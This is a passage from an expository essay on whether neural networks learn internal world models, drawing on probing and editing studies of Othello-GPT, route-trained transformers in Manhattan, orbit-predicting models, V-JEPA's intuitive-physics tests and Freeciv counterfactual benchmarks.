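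Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the network linearly encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Li and colleagues had concluded that the code for the board was nonlinear because they probed for the discs' colour. Suppose one unit outputs +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". When black is to move, +1 means black, and when white is to move, it means white. A linear probe for colour has fixed weights, so it can't reverse the sign every turn, even if another unit records whose turn it is. Linear probes for colour reached about 75 per cent accuracy, while those for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6 per cent.

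Editing the model's representation of the board also became simpler, because adding the "mine" direction for one square to the activations was enough to change the predicted moves, with an average of 0.10 errors. Baldwin (2024) repeated both the probes and the edits with similar success in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*.

### One model or many rules

A person who plays Othello applies one rule for flipping discs anywhere on the board. Othello-GPT seems to use many separate rules, each tied to particular squares. A later analysis found a unit that responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The unit pushes the encoded state of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". It doesn't apply the same rule when the pattern is shifted to another part of the board, where other units respond instead. It also responds in some positions where it shouldn't,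 and later layers correct the mistake. Hundreds of other units each detect patterns that make one particular move legal.

On this view, the network has a large collection of local rules whose results usually add up to the right board. Its late-game behaviour fits this view. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct set of legal moves could increasingly be read at an earlier layer than the complete board. With few squares left, shortcuts such as "empty and surrounded" may be enough to find the legal moves. Yet editing the network's internal board still changed its predicted moves in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network seems to use both the shortcuts and the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe could read the board even from a single-layer network, which can compute little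 beyond shallow rules.

The objection mainly concerns dynamics, though it is often presented as a refutation of the world model. The board can be correct even if a thousand small rules produced it, and the edits show that the network uses it. The network also could not have updated the board move by move as a person does, because a game has up to 60 moves, the network has eight layers, and a transformer can't pass the finished board from one move back to its early layers for the next. The local rules suggest that Othello-GPT should make mistakes in rare patterns that none of them covers, where a player with the general rule would not.

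Networks can also encode something about the future. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, internally represents the best future moves, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven kinds of language model, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, all of them chose an illegal next move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When asked for two moves in a row, they failed in 2.8 to 6.2 per cent of cases. If errors on each move were independent, the rate should have been below 0.2 per cent. Yuan and Søgaard also found that a linear map could closely align the models' internal features. They take this as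 further evidence that the models share a representation of the board, but networks trained on the same lists could also have learned the same shortcuts, so the edits remain the better evidence.

### A map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, each given as a starting point, a destination and the directions of travel between them. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of places 97 per cent of the time. Nearly all its turns were legal, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection from its activations with 91 per cent accuracy.

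Making legal moves in a game is weak evidence that a network represents the board. Consider a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that keeps no record of the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

Vafa and colleagues therefore used two tests on longer sequences. The *compression* test compares two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination, and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The *distinction* test compares routes that end in different places, and checks whether the network accepts sequences of turns that are possible from one place but not the other. They also replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones, as if a road were closed.

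| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | about 100% | about 100% |
| Compression (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, share of distinguishing sequences found | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes when 10% of turns are detours | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes when 75% of turns are detours | 0% | 74% |

The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, adding false streets only when a route couldn't be drawn with real ones. The map included streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When the researchers instead used correct routes with mistakes inserted at the network's own error rate, the map was much closer to Manhattan, so scattered mistakes didn't seem to explain the false streets in the network's map.

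The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games passed the same tests, while the version trained on championship games mostly failed to treat openings alike when they led to the same board. In both Othello and driving, networks trained on random games or routes recovered more structure than those trained on expert games or efficient routes, probably because experts and efficient drivers encounter few of the possible situations.

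### The map inside the taxi network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's activations and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found a direction for each of 4,516 intersections, and for 99.6 per cent of these they could detect the taxi's presence with at least 90 per cent accuracy. Changing the taxi's encoded position to an intersection next to the destination could make the network output the turn leading to the destination.

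They also tested dynamics directly, which few studies do:

1. Insert the direction for one intersection into the activations.
2. Give the network a legal move, such as "north".
3. See which intersection's direction grows most.

The correct neighbour ranked first for 76.6 per cent of streets and in the top five for 93.3 per cent. This is far above chance, given thousands of intersections, but the first-ranked intersection was still wrong for nearly a quarter of streets.

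A separate part of the activations encodes the direction of the destination. When Beckmann and colleagues removed that part, the network still made legal turns but rarely reached distant places.

A network with a good map can still produce strange routes if noise obscures its position. Thousands of intersections share a small region of the activation space, so the directions that represent them overlap. Training rides typically started nine moves from the destination, but the places in the mapping test were typically 32 moves apart. Late in such long rides, the signal for the true position weakens, and noise can make the signal for a wrong intersection the strongest. The network then makes a turn that would be legal at that intersection. Strengthening the signal for the true position or removing the noise made most of these errors much less likely.

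Compression scores had the same weakness. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes and found that the network had encoded the right intersection after both routes in every pair, including 94 pairs that failed the test. The errors occurred in the ride that followed. Moving the destination farther away, without changing the routes, lowered the score from 0.983 to 0.167.

This reply is convincing for the random-walk network, which satisfies the state claim and most of the dynamics claim but uses its map unreliably on unfamiliar journeys. It is less convincing for the network trained on shortest routes. That network also had a readable position, but it failed after a handful of detours, so it may have learned routes more than the layout of the streets.

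People's mental maps can be inconsistent too. San Diego is east of Reno, but Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe (1978) found that most people place it to the west, presumably because California lies mostly west of Nevada. People also seem to combine a map with rules of thumb, so an inconsistent map doesn't by itself make a network unlike a person.

### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be from the fact that they move in ellipses. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a force that also applies to apples and tides:

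*F* = *G* *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> / *r*²

Here *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the masses of two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits had also learned Newton's law of gravitation. They trained it on 10 million sequences from simulated solar systems, and its predictions for new ones accounted for over 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

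They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its outputs. For one sample of solar systems, the formula made force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), which does not depend on distance. Another sample gave sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*<sub>1</sub>). None of the five samples gave Newton's law, but the same search recovered it from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

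This was one case of a more general method, the *inductive bias probe*, which tests how a network generalises from a few examples. For Othello, researchers give every possible board a random label, 0 or 1. They train the network further on a few move lists, each with the label of the board it leads to, then test it on new lists. A network that generalises based on the board should give the same label to two lists that lead to the same board, and often different labels to lists that lead to different boards. Repeating this with many random labellings gives a score for each of these two behaviours, where 1 is perfect.

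The transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 for treating the same board alike and 0.624 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no earlier training on games scored 0.708 and 0.843 on the same measures. Training on Othello had therefore not made the board a more natural basis for new tasks. The pretrained networks tended to treat different boards alike when they had the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to draw the board, it often got discs wrong but still drew a board with exactly the right legal moves.

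Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi network, which represents intersections with the same exits by similar directions, but they regard it as useful. A taxi that confuses two such intersections will still make a legal turn, and can often recover its position afterwards. Grouping situations by the available moves is sensible when only the next move matters, but is a handicap for judging which player has more discs in Othello.

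### Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the set-up of the orbit study more than the transformer. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol. Neighbouring bins started out with unrelated vectors, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. It learned this only partly, and the best linear estimate of position from its vectors explained 86 per cent of the variation, which is too imprecise to calculate a force that depends on distance.

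Liu and colleagues gave their network plain coordinates and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions it could see. Over a short time step Δ*t*, Newton's laws need only two:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (Δ*t*)²

If a planet's coordinate was 1.00 and is now 1.10, its acceleration is −0.5 and the time step is 0.2, the next value is about 2.20 − 1.00 − 0.02, or 1.18. A network that sees only two positions has to work out the acceleration, and therefore the force. With a hundred positions, it can fit an ellipse and follow the curve. Linear probes found the expected difference:

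| Positions the network can see | Variation in force explained | Variation in the ellipse's measurements explained |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

These results come from probes, so they don't show that the network uses the force it encodes. Liu and colleagues also had to limit the network's context to suit a law they already knew. A longer context gave better predictions, so nothing in the task favoured a Newtonian solution over a Keplerian one.

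Failing to find a force is also weaker evidence against a world model than it seems. Because the simulated planets didn't attract one another, an ellipse correctly describes both a planet's state and how it will change. Kepler's model fails only under different conditions, such as when a second star enters the system, and most people couldn't predict the orbits then either. Michael McCloskey and colleagues (1980) asked students to draw the path of a ball as it left a curved tube. Many drew a curve, although the ball goes straight.

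### A box behind the screen

Even people who mispredict a ball's path expect the ball to go on existing when it rolls behind a sofa. Such expectations make up *intuitive physics*. Psychologists test them in infants by *violation of expectation*, comparing how long an infant looks at a possible and an impossible event. Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman (1985) showed five-month-olds a screen swinging back and forth like a drawbridge, then put a box behind it. In the possible event, the screen stopped when it reached the hidden box. In the impossible event, it swung all the way through, as if the box were not there. Infants looked longer at the impossible event, although it repeated the movement they had already grown used to.

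A video network has no looking time, but researchers can measure how badly it predicts what comes next. If **z**<sub>*t*</sub> is the vector the network computes for the next part of a film and **ẑ**<sub>*t*</sub> is the vector it predicted from the earlier part, its surprise is

surprise = ‖**ẑ**<sub>*t*</sub> − **z**<sub>*t*</sub>‖

A network passes this test if its prediction error is greater for the impossible film of a matched pair. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido et al., 2025) applied the test to V-JEPA, a network trained to predict hidden parts of ordinary videos. V-JEPA predicts learned vectors rather than pixels. On IntPhys, a set of simple animated scenes, it picked out the impossible film 98 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A pixel-predicting network and several language models that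 accept video input scored much closer to chance. A version of V-JEPA trained on only a week of unique footage still did better than guessing.

IntPhys makes simple shortcuts difficult because its designers built the impossible films by recombining parts of the possible ones. V-JEPA's result is therefore good evidence that a network can learn to expect hidden objects to persist without built-in knowledge of objects. This challenges the claim that a learner needs core knowledge from the start, though it doesn't show where infants' knowledge of objects comes from. Unlike V-JEPA, infants have eyes and brains shaped by evolution, and they also learn by touching and moving things.

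On two other sets of films, V-JEPA scored only 66 and 62 per cent. It did well when an object vanished or changed shape, but poorly when objects collided or when it had to remember an earlier event, such as a demonstration that a container had no bottom. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes and colleagues, 2025) used more complex and realistic scenes to test for the expectation that objects persist, keep their properties, move continuously and don't pass through one another. Adults were nearly perfect, while most of the video networks and language models of the time were at or near chance. V-JEPA's expectations in the simple scenes were evidently narrower than a general grasp of object permanence.

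### Forecasting and intervening

Predicting how a film continues is also different from predicting what an action would do. An observer can use a barometer's falling needle to forecast a storm, but pushing the needle down won't bring rain. Kim draws on a standard result in the theory of causation that, without further assumptions, a model trained only to predict observations doesn't determine what would happen under other actions.

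Two benchmarks from 2026 test this with Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations expand, trade and fight. A game has the advantage that researchers can save it, change one thing and play on from both versions. ForecastBench-Sim includes a pilot test of forecasts for edited games. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVWORLDBENCH*, go further and separate three abilities. A language model reads reports from a game and has to:

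- forecast quantities and events, such as a civilisation's wealth or the capture of a city;
- infer hidden facts, such as how aggressive each civilisation is, which the game's records can confirm;
- predict how the outcome will change after an edit, such as extra gold in a treasury.

For the edits, the main score compares each predicted change *d̂* with the real change *d*:

*C* = 1 − Σ|*d̂* − *d*| / Σ|*d*|

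If two edits change an outcome by +2 and −1, a model that predicts no change scores 0. One that predicts +6 and −1 gets both directions right but scores 1 − 4/3, or −0.33.

All eleven models scored below zero in the main setting, meaning that predicting no change would have been more accurate. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at −0.08. Ten of the eleven predicted the direction of change better than chance, but they tended to exaggerate its size, and many reacted just as strongly to harmless control edits. Skill at forecasting didn't guarantee the other abilities. GLM-5.3 was the best at forecasting quantities but ranked the civilisations by personality no better than chance.

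The models did poorly partly because they had limited information about this version of the game. GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60 by itself and +0.13 with tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities. Chance events in the game limit the best possible score to about 0.39. In a smaller test, the same model predicted the effects of edits best when it first wrote a program that simulated the game and then ran it, which is close to Craik's idea. Nobody tested people on these tasks, and people often misjudge the effects of their actions too, so the gap the benchmark found between two abilities in language models may not be wider than in people.

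### Perception, objects and rules

Spelke and Susan Carey propose that perception delivers surfaces and colours, core systems keep track of objects, and explicit rules such as Newton's come later and build on both. Knowledge at one level can fail to guide behaviour that depends on another. Neil Berthier and colleagues (2000) rolled a ball behind a screen with four doors, where it hit a wall whose top was visible and stopped. Most two-year-olds opened the wrong door, although far younger infants look longer when one solid object seems to pass through another. Two-year-olds apparently cannot yet use whatever guides this looking when they search for an object.

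Some networks have separate levels because their designers built them in. Luis Piloto and colleagues (2022) trained a network called PLATO on films in which each object was already marked out, and it learned to predict how the objects would move. After as little as 28 hours of film, it showed human-like surprise at several kinds of impossible event, and versions without separate objects did worse. V-JEPA passed similar tests without having objects marked out, but its surprise is a single number for the whole scene, so its success doesn't show that it tracks objects one by one. Editing the encoded position of one hidden object, as researchers did with discs and taxis, would be a better test.

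Othello-GPT's representations appear in a rough order across its layers. Information about which squares are empty is available after the first round of attention, the complete board usually appears in the middle layers, and the legal moves follow. Late in the game, though, the legal moves can appear before the board. In the taxi network, representations of legal moves and of the direction to the destination also matured during training before the network could determine its location precisely.

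The evidence is weakest that neural networks represent general rules. Othello-GPT's rule for flipping discs is tied to particular squares, so it tracks the board and applies the rules in the same computation. A person who has learned to flip discs on one edge of the board can do it on any other edge and can explain the rule to someone who has never played.
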